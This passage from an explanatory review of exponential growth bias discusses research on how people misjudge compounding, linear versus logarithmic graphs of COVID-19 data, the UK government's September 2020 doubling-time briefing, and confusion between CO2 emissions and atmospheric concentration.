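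The experiment also tested which questions people can answer, but an official can tell them the answer. For consumer credit, Schonger and Sele suggest that regulators consider making lenders state doubling times and even the final amount due. Lenders can do so because the contract fixes the interest rate. An epidemic's growth rate isn't fixed, and "a million cases in 30 days" and "30 days until we reach a million" are both forecasts that depend on it staying the same. "Cases have been doubling every 3 days" describes only what has happened so far, so it is the safest of the three statements when the future is uncertain, but it leaves the listener to work out what will happen next.

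According to Analytik News, Schonger and Sele observed that Swiss health authorities often used doubling times during the pandemic but said little about time gained, while the press mostly reported case numbers.

The subject matter can affect estimates as much as the choice of units. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, asked 354 American adults what $30,000 in savings would be worth after 30 years at 10% interest, and what a $30,000 car would cost after 30 years of 10% inflation. The correct answer to both questions is $523,482. Participants had a calculator available, and their median answers were $300,000 for the savings and $150,000 for the car. Evidently, many people who can handle compounding in a familiar setting fail to apply it in another.

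### Teaching people to calculate growth

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, tested the effects of teaching people the rule of 72. In 2014 they showed American online workers a video about compound interest that included the rule, while a control group watched one about index funds. In 2018 they ran a second experiment with different workers and added practice problems and automatic feedback to the compound-interest video. The control group had a lesson on diversifying investments, also with practice problems and feedback.

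Both versions worked about equally well by the usual measure, a short test of compound interest. Scores rose from 39% to 68% with the video alone, and from 37% to 69% with practice and feedback.

The researchers also examined whether people made better decisions. They asked each person what amount of money today they would value the same as $20 in 36 days and, separately, the same as the proceeds of $10 invested for 36 days at 2% a day. The two offers are practically identical, so anyone who understands compounding should value them equally. In the control groups, the two valuations differed by about 25 cents per dollar of the future payment. The video alone left this gap almost unchanged, at 23 cents. With practice and feedback, it fell from 26 cents to 19.

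The video on its own failed because it made everyone more optimistic about compound interest, including people who already overestimated it. Ambuehl and colleagues traced this effect to the rhetoric. They tested a version that left out the rule of 72 but kept the anecdotes about small investments growing into fortunes and a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compound interest. It changed people's valuations about as much as the full video but barely improved their test scores. A version with the rule but without the rhetoric improved test scores but had little effect on valuations. Trying to correct the bias by stressing how astonishing exponential growth is may therefore raise people's estimates without making them more accurate. The evidence for practice and feedback is a little weaker because it comes from comparing two experiments held four years apart with different participants.

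Foltice reports more encouraging results from a tutorial of 5 to 10 minutes, in which half of the participants learned the formula for compound growth and half used an interactive spreadsheet. Across both groups, the share of correct answers with a calculator or spreadsheet rose from about a third to 64%, and estimates without one also improved greatly. The two methods reduced the bias equally well. But Foltice had no untaught control group, and the questions after the tutorial used the same starting sum, interest rates and period as earlier ones, so participants may have remembered answers they had already calculated. Foltice did not test whether the improvement lasted.

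*In Equations We Trust* (Foltice and Langer, 2016) found that people who already know the formula tend to make better estimates without a calculator. Knowing the formula may improve their intuition, or people who are good with numbers may be more likely to learn it. *Exponential Growth Bias Matters* (Foltice and Langer, 2015), a study of American undergraduates, found no significant difference in bias between first-year students and those further into their degrees, although more of the older students said they had learned about compound interest.

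A formula also helps only when people know where it applies. With calculators, the German business students came within 10% of the correct answer on 89% of the simplest questions, but on only 10% of the hardest, such as those about saving a fixed sum every year. Unlike Levy and Tasoff's Californian students, they offered slightly too much for help, an average of €8.52 for a calculator worth €7.04 to them. But they offered just as much on the hardest questions, where it was worth only €1.62. Some participants in *In Equations We Trust* who knew the savings formula applied a version of it to loans that borrowers were repaying, and gave answers well above the original debt.

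## Do graphs help, and which axis should they use?

Graphs spare people the arithmetic but don't always improve their estimates. Wagenaar's group found in the 1970s that people underestimated growth even more from a graph than from a list of numbers. In 2020, when newspapers and governments were publishing epidemic curves on both linear and logarithmic axes, several research teams tested which axis worked better. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the teams measured different things. People read past events more accurately from a linear axis. A logarithmic axis often helps them judge where fast growth is heading, but they misread its numbers and tend to find the same epidemic less alarming.

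### How people extrapolate from each axis

Suppose a graph of the 1,000-case example ends on day 30, at 1,024,000 cases, and a reader wants to know the number on day 39. Cases double three more times by then, so the answer is 8,192,000.

On a linear axis, the reader has to continue a curve that keeps getting steeper. The typical mistake is to continue it at its last slope. Cases rose by 512,000 in the last 3 days, so a reader who makes this mistake adds 512,000 three times and gets 2,560,000, less than a third of the correct number.

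On a logarithmic axis, the reader only has to extend a straight line. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots and found that people are good at this. Turning the height of the line back into a number is harder. The point halfway between 100,000 and 1 million stands for about 316,000, but someone used to linear axes will read it as 550,000. The other typical mistake is to ignore the numbers and take the straight line for modest, steady growth. Someone who makes both mistakes can overestimate how many cases there will be and underestimate how fast they are multiplying.

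### Reading values and making predictions

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested both skills on 95 students in Vilnius. The students saw a graph of invented daily COVID-19 cases in three countries. Spain and the Czech Republic had large outbreaks, with Spain's further along, and Finland had a small one. Each student saw either a linear or a logarithmic axis, chosen at random.

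| Question | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| In which of two periods did Spain's daily cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

Most errors on the logarithmic axis came from reading it as linear. Spain's point for day 6 lay halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000, which means about 300 cases, but many students answered 500. On the second question, 52% of the logarithmic group thought the two increases were equal, because the curve had climbed the same distance in both periods.

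The researchers conclude that a linear axis is better for describing data and a logarithmic one for predicting growth. The claim about predicting growth rests mainly on the fourth question, which students could answer by comparing slopes without reading any numbers. On a fifth question, students had to estimate the number of Czech cases on day 10, which was 640. The linear group averaged about 350 and the logarithmic group about 1,100, so the logarithmic axis replaced a large underestimate with a large overestimate. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues argue that overestimating is often the better mistake in an epidemic, which may be true but doesn't make the forecasts more accurate.

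After these questions, the students saw two slides of explanation and the same graph with extra labels and gridlines, and could change their answers. With a logarithmic axis, correct answers about day 6 rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. For the linear axis, the slides pointed out that outbreaks can differ in size and timing, and correct answers to the fourth question rose from 61% to 93%. All the students saw the explanation, so some of the improvement may come from a second look at the same questions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the labels.

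In *An extended logarithmic visualization improves forecasting accuracy for exponentially growing numbers*, Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2025) found that forecasts improved when they moved the vertical axis of a logarithmic graph to the right and extended the horizontal axis to the forecast date. A reader can then follow the line to its end and find the scale there. Small tick marks between the labels didn't help. Eye movements suggested that people noticed the marks but had trouble converting a position into a number, and they did worst with values midway between two labels. Printing more numbers on the axis is therefore probably more useful than adding marks.

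The range of a linear axis also matters. The 122 volunteers in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* saw the first 20 days of invented outbreaks and estimated the number of cases on day 30. The vertical axis ended at either 1,000 cases or 10,000, as it might if the graph also showed a country with a larger outbreak. People underestimated most when growth was fast and a linear axis ran to 10,000, which flattened the curve against the bottom of the graph. The range made no difference on a logarithmic axis.

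For the three fastest outbreaks, though, the logarithmic axis was generally no better than a linear axis that ended at 1,000, so some of its apparent advantage may come from comparing it with badly scaled linear graphs. The volunteers had also read an introduction to logarithmic axes, which most newspaper readers have not.

Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic axis reduced underestimation, as did showing a smooth curve instead of scattered points. They suggest that people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which partly revives Jones's idea that people perceive exponential growth as a polynomial. Daily case counts are very noisy, so a smoothed line might help on either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

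### Effects on worry and policy

During the pandemic, researchers also studied whether the axis changed what people felt and which policies they supported. In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's total deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked which of two recent weeks had the larger increase. On the linear axis 84% answered correctly, against 41% on the logarithmic one. For a similar question about an invented disease, their regression results imply 92% and 10%. Deaths were rising by more each week but by a smaller percentage, so the logarithmic curve climbed less in the second week, and anyone who judged by how far it climbed would choose the wrong week.

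The linear group also made better predictions. Its average prediction for total deaths a week later was 63,429, compared with 71,250 for the logarithmic group and a true figure of 54,256. Both averages were too high, so neither shows exponential growth bias. American deaths grew by about 5% a day in the week that people had to predict, much more slowly than the cases in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which grew by an average of 31% to 38% a day. At 5% a day, linear and exponential growth differ by only about 4% after seven days, so continuing the last slope works well.

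A reader raised a related objection in a comment on *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, the team's summary for the London School of Economics. The questions all concerned changes over about a week, which are easy to see on a linear graph. The linear axis also had a label every 10,000 deaths, while the logarithmic one had none between 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers replied that they had copied the graphs from a popular website to make the test realistic, but couldn't rule out a different result with other questions or a better logarithmic graph.

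Romano and colleagues' findings about policy are weaker than their paper's title suggests. The group shown the linear axis wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less supportive of closing them and expected to wear masks less often. These differences appear only after statistical adjustment. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the axis made no significant difference to any of the four policy questions, and the linear group's slightly greater worry about the health crisis could be due to chance.

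The adjustment controlled for whether people had understood the graph, but the axis had strongly affected their understanding. Only a minority answered correctly with a logarithmic axis, and they were probably better at mathematics than the many who answered correctly with a linear one. Comparing these two groups undoes the benefit of random assignment, so the unadjusted result is more trustworthy.

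Without the adjustment, the American result agrees with a Canadian one. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020. One group saw the country's total cases on a linear axis, another saw them on a logarithmic axis and a third saw no graph. All three groups supported the instruction to stay at home nearly equally and expected people to return to work at similar times. But 54% of respondents chose the highest possible level of support, which left little room for a graph to raise it. Sevi and colleagues add that people may already have formed firm opinions, or seen so many graphs that they learned nothing new from one more.

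Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, did find effects in a series of experiments with workers recruited online. In one, 265 people looked at graphs of the epidemic in four countries and rated each on seven-point scales. The average rating for speed of growth was 5.3 with a linear axis and 4.5 with a logarithmic one. The differences were much smaller for perceived danger (5.85 against 5.67) and the need for strict policies (5.42 against 5.16). Ratings were also lower with a logarithmic axis in a larger experiment with 891 people.

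Ryan and Evers's evidence on accuracy is less clear. In the first two experiments, the tests they had committed to in advance showed no significant difference between the axes. Errors were larger with a logarithmic axis only in a later analysis that limited the influence of extreme guesses. They consider that analysis more suitable for such scattered data. In the experiment with 891 people, predictions for three days ahead were less accurate with a logarithmic axis for all four countries. Across both axes, more than 70% of predictions in the first two experiments were too low.

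Differences in how the researchers asked about policy probably explain much of the disagreement. Ryan and Evers asked people to judge several countries, most of them foreign, from the graphs in front of them. Sevi and colleagues asked Canadians about an instruction they were already living under. The axis made no difference when Ryan and Evers asked Americans whether they planned to wear masks and keep their distance, but it did when they asked whether people would do so more or less than they already were. The axis clearly affects how fast people think cases are growing. It has a smaller effect on what they want done, and that effect may disappear when they already hold a firm view.

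### Newspaper trajectory charts

Some of the best-known charts of 2020 placed many countries on one logarithmic axis. They usually started each curve on the day a country passed a fixed number of cases, often 100, so that readers could compare outbreaks that began weeks apart. According to the World Economic Forum's *A data visualization expert answers 5 key questions on coronavirus graphics* (2020), John Burn-Murdoch, who made such charts for the *Financial Times*, wanted to show where each country was, where it would be in a few days and how it compared with others. He did not adjust for population. Doing so would have moved each curve down the logarithmic axis without changing its slope, which shows the growth rate.

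Constant undercounting also leaves the slope unchanged on a log axis. If a country always detects one infection in ten, its curve has the same slope as if it detected them all. But if testing expands, the slope rises even if the disease is spreading no faster.

Logarithmic charts were most useful for spotting a change in the trend. In the *New York Times* article *A Different Way to Chart the Spread of Coronavirus*, Chang (2020) plotted cases in Italy and the United States up to 19 March on both linear and logarithmic axes. The two curves looked similar on the linear axis. The logarithmic axis showed that Italy's curve had begun to flatten after its national lockdown, while American cases were still doubling about every three days.

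Many of these charts had faint straight guide lines that showed what doubling every two days, three days or week would look like. These lines are easy to misread because the curve's position among them shows the average growth rate since the start, and only the slope at its end shows the current rate. Suppose a country starts at 100 cases, and cases double every 2 days for 10 days and then every 5 days for another 10. After 20 days, cases have doubled seven times to 12,800, which puts the curve close to the guide line for doubling every 3 days, although cases are now doubling every 5 days. An axis on which each gridline marks a doubling would be simpler, because a reader could count the days the curve takes to climb from one gridline to the next.

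There is little evidence that ordinary readers could use these charts as intended. Ryan and Evers asked 384 people to rank three countries by how soon their cases would double, a comparison for which a logarithmic axis should be ideal. People did no better with it than with a linear axis. Ritchie (2020) acknowledged in *How to read the famous coronavirus trajectory chart* that the charts were "not always straightforward to read" and recommended a video explainer by the news site Vox. Ryan and Evers tested a clip of under two minutes from a Vox explainer, which weakened but did not remove the tendency to see less growth and danger on a logarithmic axis.

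Burn-Murdoch said he wanted to make people aware of how serious the situation was without causing panic. The experiments suggest that a logarithmic axis makes people somewhat less alarmed, which is an advantage only if they were too alarmed before.

### Choosing an axis for the audience

For the general public, a linear axis is the better default for showing what has happened, provided that its range fits the data. But it is a poor way to show what fast growth will lead to. To show that, communicators should state the doubling time and print the projected number on the graph, with a note that the projection assumes the growth rate will hold.

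In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, the preprint of their paper, Ryan and Evers advise using logarithmic graphs for the public only when necessary. They may be necessary for comparing outbreaks of very different sizes, in which case the graph needs numbers on the intermediate gridlines and a sentence on how to read them. Romano and colleagues suggest showing both axes if a communicator doesn't want to rely on the linear one alone. This sounds sensible, but they did not test it, because adding a third group would have made each group smaller.

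For a technical audience, a logarithmic axis is the natural choice for checking whether growth is still exponential, finding when the rate changed or comparing quantities of very different sizes. But people with technical training can still misread the values, so they also need the important ones printed on the graph. Before the lesson, the computer science students in Vilnius did no better than the language students, although they were more confident. Menge and colleagues found in 2018 that only 56% of the American ecologists they surveyed correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for linear ones.

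## Did explaining exponential growth change responses to COVID-19?

Short explanations raised people's estimates of future cases much more than their support for restrictions. In three experiments with Americans and Germans, estimating growth in steps more than doubled the average estimate. Support for restrictions rose in the first experiment, in March 2020, and barely changed in the last, in early 2022. None of the three measured whether people then stayed at home or saw fewer friends. Warnings about growth can also look wrong if growth slows afterwards, a problem the British government's advisers faced in the autumn of 2020.

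### Three American studies

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports three studies by the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast. They recruited Americans in the second half of March 2020 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants underestimated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did, but they also gave higher numbers than liberals for the first three days, so they weren't simply playing down the outbreak. This study tested people's memory of the news as much as their grasp of compounding.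 Someone who remembered one figure from the week and guessed the others could easily give numbers that rose too slowly.

In the second study, one randomly chosen group first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, and that the number of American patients was doubling every three days. This group's guesses curved more than the control group's but were still too flat. The group also supported social distancing more strongly (P = 0.019, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time).

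The result seems to contradict Schonger and Sele, whose students knew about the bias and still guessed too low. But the warning also included the doubling time, which the control group did not see. The doubling time alone could have improved the guesses, and it could have alarmed people enough to favour distancing.

The third study avoided this problem by telling everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but one group first made estimates for four dates in between, three days apart. This group's final estimates were on average 173% higher than the control group's. The group was also more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown (P = 0.024).

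### Estimating in steps

The method replaces one hard calculation with several easy ones. The United States had roughly 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March 2020 and roughly 50,000 on 25 March. To estimate the number on 9 April, a person who expects the doubling to continue writes down a figure for every third day, each twice the one before.

| Date | Doubling every 3 days | Adding 25,000 every 3 days |
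|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 28 March | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 31 March | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 April | 400,000 | 125,000 |
| 6 April | 800,000 | 150,000 |
| 9 April | 1,600,000 | 175,000 |

Each step is as long as the doubling time, so people only have to multiply by 2. The method is less helpful when people have to find the multiplier themselves. In *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, Banerjee and Majumdar (2020) gave online participants American case counts from three dates, each five days apart (338, 1,312 and 4,661), without naming the country. Participants predicted the count 25 days after the last date and earned a bonus if they came within 5%. Predicting in five-day steps reduced the bias but did not remove it.

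Two other methods removed the bias. Some participants saw the true count after every step, and others saw a range from a statistical model that had a 90% chance of containing the next count. Both methods made the task much easier, because by the last step the first group had to predict only five days ahead, and the range gave the second group an approximate answer. But a health agency can also publish a forecast range, which may be more practical than teaching the public to calculate.

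People who did the arithmetic correctly could still make a bad forecast, because growth had slowed by April. Doubling 50,000 five times gives 1.6 million, about three times too many cases for 9 April. A curve that Banerjee and Majumdar fitted to the actual American counts reaches only about 560,000 on 11 April.

### Did support for restrictions rise?

It is hard to judge how much the March 2020 studies changed opinion, because Lammers and colleagues give P values for support in the text of their article but not the number of participants or the size of the change. They also report a mediation analysis, a statistical test which showed that the higher estimates could account for the greater support in the third study. This doesn't prove that the estimates caused the support, because the researchers randomly assigned the method of estimating, not the estimates themselves. People who estimated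 in steps also wrote down five rising numbers instead of one and probably spent longer thinking about the outbreak. Either of these differences, rather than the higher estimates, might have changed their opinions.

Some of the answers may also have been careless. When Jäckle and Ettensperger reanalysed the data, they found very high estimates even at the first step and suggested that 10% to 15% of participants had not read the questions properly or had clicked at random. Random answers push up the average in this task, because a guess can be far too high but can't fall below zero.

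Jäckle and Ettensperger repeated the third study in November 2020 with 124 German university students. Those who estimated in steps gave answers 142% higher on average. Their approval of limits on social contact was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for differences such as sex and political views. Approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks and part-time online schooling did not differ significantly. The group that estimated in steps was also told to double the number every three days, while the control group had to notice the doubling themselves, so the comparison tests the steps and the hint together.

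A larger replication found even less effect on opinion. Jäckle and Waldvogel (2022), in *Attitudes toward Coronavirus Protection Measures among German School Students*, gave the same task to 563 students in and around Freiburg in early 2022. The steps again more than doubled the average estimate. The researchers then asked about five policies and five precautions students might take themselves. The only significant change was in approval of alternating between online and classroom teaching, which rose by about half a point out of ten.

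That one result could easily be due to chance. If ten outcomes are independent and a treatment affects none of them, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results of the two German experiments also differ. The explanation changed views on contact limits only in 2020, and on part-time online schooling only in 2022.

The timing may explain why the American results were stronger. In March 2020 the virus was new, people were frightened and many were still deciding what they thought of lockdowns. By 2022 the German students had lived with restrictions for two years. They had also heard a lot about exponential growth, and 83% correctly chose "exponentially" when asked how the virus spreads if nothing is done to stop it. Without help, though, their estimates were closer to linear growth, so politicians who only repeated the phrase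 "exponential growth" probably did not convey much.

### Did the bias predict what people did?

In surveys, people who misjudged growth reported taking slightly fewer precautions. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, surveyed 334 people in 43 countries in March 2020. Participants saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed country and predicted the next two. They also reported how often they washed their hands, used sanitiser and wore masks.

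The claim in the paper's abstract that people with the bias showed "markedly reduced compliance" overstates the result. Errors on the prediction tasks explained less than 1% of the variation in reported precautions. Errors in predicting cases in a participant's own country explained slightly more, about 2%. People with a larger bias were also more satisfied with their government's response and less troubled by other people breaking the rules.

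*Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior* (Nikolov, Pape and colleagues, 2020) followed about 900 people in seven US states between May and July 2020. Those who did worse on five questions about exponential growth reported less social distancing, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and cognitive ability. Demographic characteristics, especially ethnicity, income and party, mattered more. The researchers marked each answer about growth as right or wrong, whether a wrong guess was too high or too low, so their index measured trouble with compounding in general rather than underestimation specifically.

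Neither survey observed behaviour directly, and neither could establish what caused it. People who followed the news closely, for example, may have both understood the epidemic better and taken more care. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* (Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 253 Polish students in which graphs of rising case numbers did not significantly change what the students intended to do. Students who worried about their health were more willing to follow the rules, and those who worried about losing personal freedom were less willing.

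Banerjee and Majumdar did observe a real choice, but a financial one. Participants could invest up to 50 cents in a fund that followed the stock market of the country whose cases they were predicting. Those who had help with their predictions invested less, which the researchers attribute to their smaller bias. A better grasp of growth can therefore affect a decision, at least one that follows directly from the prediction. Wearing a mask or staying at home also depends on habit, politics, fear and what other people are doing.

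Some estimates were too high. In the 43-country survey, the average prediction for the early phase of an outbreak was above the true number because a few people gave enormous answers. The median was far too low, at 1,081 cases in the fifth week when the true average was 9,189. When Schonger and Sele described slow growth by its doubling time, the median answer was slightly too high. A message that pushes everyone's estimates upwards therefore makes some people less accurate.

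### The British briefing of September 2020

British officials described the epidemic by its case totals, its doubling time and R, which shows whether infections are rising but not how fast. On 21 September 2020, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, chose the doubling time for a televised warning. According to the transcript, *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Vallance and Whitty, 2020), Vallance first gave the level, an estimated 6,000 new infections a day. He then said that the epidemic was doubling roughly every seven days and worked through the steps. If there were 5,000 cases that day, there would be 10,000 a day after one week, 20,000 after two and 40,000 after three. His chart showed reported cases rising to about 50,000 a day by mid-October, which he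 said would lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November.

Vallance said twice that the chart was "not a prediction", called the assumption of continued doubling "quite a big if" and mentioned that measures already in place should slow the spread. He said the purpose was to make sure that the doubling time did not stay at seven days.

He gave less attention to uncertainty about the current doubling time, saying only that it might be a little longer or shorter than a week. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that weekly doubling was at the faster end of the available estimates. Data from a symptom-tracking app supported it, and a large home-testing study had found only slightly slower growth. But SAGE, the scientific advisory group that Vallance and Whitty chaired, had most recently estimated growth of 2% to 7% a day. That range described the previous few weeks, so it may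 have been out of date, but using it would have changed the projection substantially.

| Assumed doubling time | Reported cases a day on 13 October |
|---|---|
| 7 days (the chart) | 49,000 |
| 10 days (growth of 7% a day) | 21,600 |
| 35 days (growth of 2% a day) | about 5,300 |

The chart had only one line. A second line for slower growth would have shown how much the projection depended on the doubling time, and that somewhat slower growth only postpones the problem. At 7% a day, cases would have reached 49,000 on 25 October, 12 days later than on the chart.

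Critics objected almost immediately. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, said many observers might consider the scenario implausible. The Conservative MP Lucy Allan called the graph sensationalist. Ed Conway of Sky News argued that if Britain followed France and Spain, it would report about 10,000 cases a day by mid-October. Full Fact replied that limited testing was reducing the number of cases those countries reported. Britain was also unlikely to do enough tests to confirm 49,000 cases in a day, however many people were infected.

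### What happened afterwards

The UK reported about 17,000 new cases on 13 October. That was roughly a third of the number on the chart, though well above Conway's 10,000. The result was closest to the projection that assumed a doubling every 10 days.

Reported cases missed many infections. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2020), which tests a sample of the population, estimated that 27,900 people a day in England were catching the virus between 2 and 8 October. The Herald reported that ONS estimates had doubled in a fortnight, from 17,200 a day in the week to 1 October to 35,200 in the week to 16 October. The next ONS estimate was 51,900, with a plausible range of 38,500 to 79,200. By the end of October, the ONS thought infections had levelled off at around 50,000 a day.

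Vallance defended the scenario when he and Whitty gave evidence to MPs on 3 November. He said that the numbers had "turned out to be very close", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). This is fair if he meant infections, although they reached 50,000 a day about a week later than the chart suggested. It is not true of reported cases, which the chart showed. The warning about deaths was more accurate. Whitty told the same hearing that daily deaths were already in the mid-200s, almost two weeks before the date in the scenario.

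The Labour MP Graham Stringer asked whether such figures merely frightened people who didn't understand models. Vallance denied that this was the aim. He argued that people otherwise tend to wait and see, and by then another three or four weeks of cases are unavoidable.

Whitty said that he based much of his advice on past data instead of long-range models. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, more than 2,500 at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 on 3 November. Three dated figures like these show both the level and the trend without requiring the audience to trust a projection. Here they also show that growth was slowing, since patient numbers doubled about every 11 days in September and every 16 or 17 days in October.

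### Conditional projections and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a conditional projection is a claim about what will happen if some condition holds, such as cases continuing to double every week. The outcome can prove a conditional projection wrong only if the condition was met.

Suppose an official announces that there are 5,000 new cases a day, and that if they keep doubling every week there will be 80,000 a day in four weeks. People are alarmed and start seeing their friends less. Cases double to 10,000 a day in the first week, but then take two weeks to double, reaching about 28,000 a day after four weeks. The official's arithmetic was correct and the warning helped, but anyone who remembers only the figure of 80,000 will think the official was wrong by a factor of nearly three, and the projection would have looked worse if people had responded more strongly.

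But someone can also say "people responded" to excuse a bad projection. Cases might have reached only 28,000 because the official overestimated the growth rate at the start, or because growth would have slowed without any warning. We can't tell from the final number alone which explanation is right.

In the British case, the government announced earlier closing times for pubs and told people to work from home if they could in the same week as the briefing. These measures may have slowed the spread. The stricter local restrictions, known as tiers, can't explain why reported cases fell short of the chart, because they came into force in most places on 14 October, the day after the chart ended. Weekly doubling may already have been too fast an assumption on 21 September. Nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to the warning, because there was no comparable country where the warning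 wasn't given.

The first part of a projection is easier to check, since it covers the time before a response could have had much effect. Another chart, which Vallance presented on 31 October, included a scenario in which deaths peaked at more than 4,000 a day. At the hearing, the MP Andrew Griffith pointed out that this scenario implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the time of the presentation, several times the real number. No later change in behaviour could explain that gap. Vallance replied that the scenario came from one of several research groups exploring a reasonable worst case, and that MPs should focus on the official six-week projections, which had tracked the data closely. Whitty agreed with Stringer that people can mistake extreme scenarios for predictions.

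Officials can make that mistake less likely by putting the condition in the same sentence as the number and showing what happens at more than one growth rate. They can also say in advance how people will know if the condition no longer holds. Vallance could have said that fewer than 10,000 cases a day by the following week would mean the doubling time had lengthened, provided testing had kept pace.

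A forecast has to allow for the public's response, which is much harder than extending a curve. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the effects of COVID-19 by the end of the year, and to give a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number. The experts, who included epidemiologists and statisticians, were more accurate than even the most numerate quarter of the public, but they still substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would get.

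## How do climate communicators convey the rate of change?

Climate communicators usually report how much the world has warmed so far. Some also give the warming per decade, compare it with earlier decades, or name the year in which warming will pass a limit. It is hard to say how well these methods work, because the best-known experiments tested other things, such as whether people understand how carbon dioxide builds up in the air and how they judge slow change on a graph.

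Exponential growth bias is a minor problem in communicating climate change. According to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by 2025 and was adding 0.27 °C a decade. At that rate warming would take about 50 years to double, whereas the pollution index in Wagenaar's experiments nearly tripled every year. Someone who projects warming by adding 0.27 °C per decade will be about right as long as the rate holds. It matters more that people judge the danger by present conditions and get used to gradual change, and that many confuse yearly emissions with the CO2 already in the air.

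### Emissions and the CO2 in the air

Emissions are a flow, measured as an amount per year, while the CO2 in the atmosphere is a stock, measured at a point in time. Emissions add to the stock, and forests and oceans take CO2 out of it. The stock grows as long as emissions exceed this uptake, even if emissions are falling.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were studying STEM or economics. The students read about CO2 in the air rising gradually and then levelling off, and had to say what emissions and uptake would produce this. Most of the answers (84%) were physically impossible, typically because emissions stayed above uptake even when the CO2 in the air had stopped rising. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared this to believing that a bath can fill faster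 than it drains and never overflow. They suggested that people match patterns, assuming that emissions level off when the CO2 in the air does.

A bath shows why steady emissions don't give a steady concentration. If both flows are constant, then

water after t minutes = starting water + (inflow − outflow) × t

In 2015 the world emitted about 36 billion tonnes of CO2, and forests and oceans took up about 18 billion. These flows can be pictured as a bath that holds 100 litres, with a tap adding 36 litres a minute and a drain removing 18.

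| Change to the tap | Inflow per minute | Net change per minute | Water after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 litres | +18 litres | 190 litres |
| Cut by a quarter | 27 litres | +9 litres | 145 litres |
| Cut by half | 18 litres | 0 | 100 litres |
| Cut by three-quarters | 9 litres | −9 litres | 55 litres |

If the tap is left alone, the amount of water in the bath nearly doubles in five minutes. Cutting the inflow by a quarter, which would be a huge achievement for emissions, still leaves the water rising half as fast as before.

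Holding the CO2 concentration steady is harder than keeping the bath level, because the bath drains at a fixed rate, while the oceans and forests take up less CO2 as emissions fall. Halving emissions would therefore not hold the concentration steady for long, and net emissions eventually have to reach zero.

News about emissions can easily mislead people who assume that the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere follows the same pattern as emissions. The headline of the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) refers to a projected fall of 0.4%. Total emissions, which include deforestation and other changes in land use, are still projected to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Their growth has slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% a year in the decade before. But emissions remain high enough to keep raising the concentration of CO2, which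 is set to reach 427.7 parts per million, 54% above its pre-industrial level.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, explains the difference between concentrations and yearly emissions in *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), under the heading "CO2 growth rates tripled". Climate scientists use "growth rate" here for the parts per million added each year, not for a percentage. A reader could easily conclude that emissions had tripled, or even that the CO2 in the air had, when the concentration in 2025 was about one and a half times its level in 1750.

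### Does the error depend on the question?

Later researchers questioned whether the MIT students had misunderstood accumulation. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, gave a similar task to 214 people taking a free online course on sustainability. Participants saw a graph in which CO2 levelled off in 2050, about 10% above its 2015 level, and chose between four pairs of curves for emissions and uptake. Some then answered a direct question about how emissions and uptake must compare for the CO2 in the air to stabilise, and others answered an equivalent question about water in a bath.

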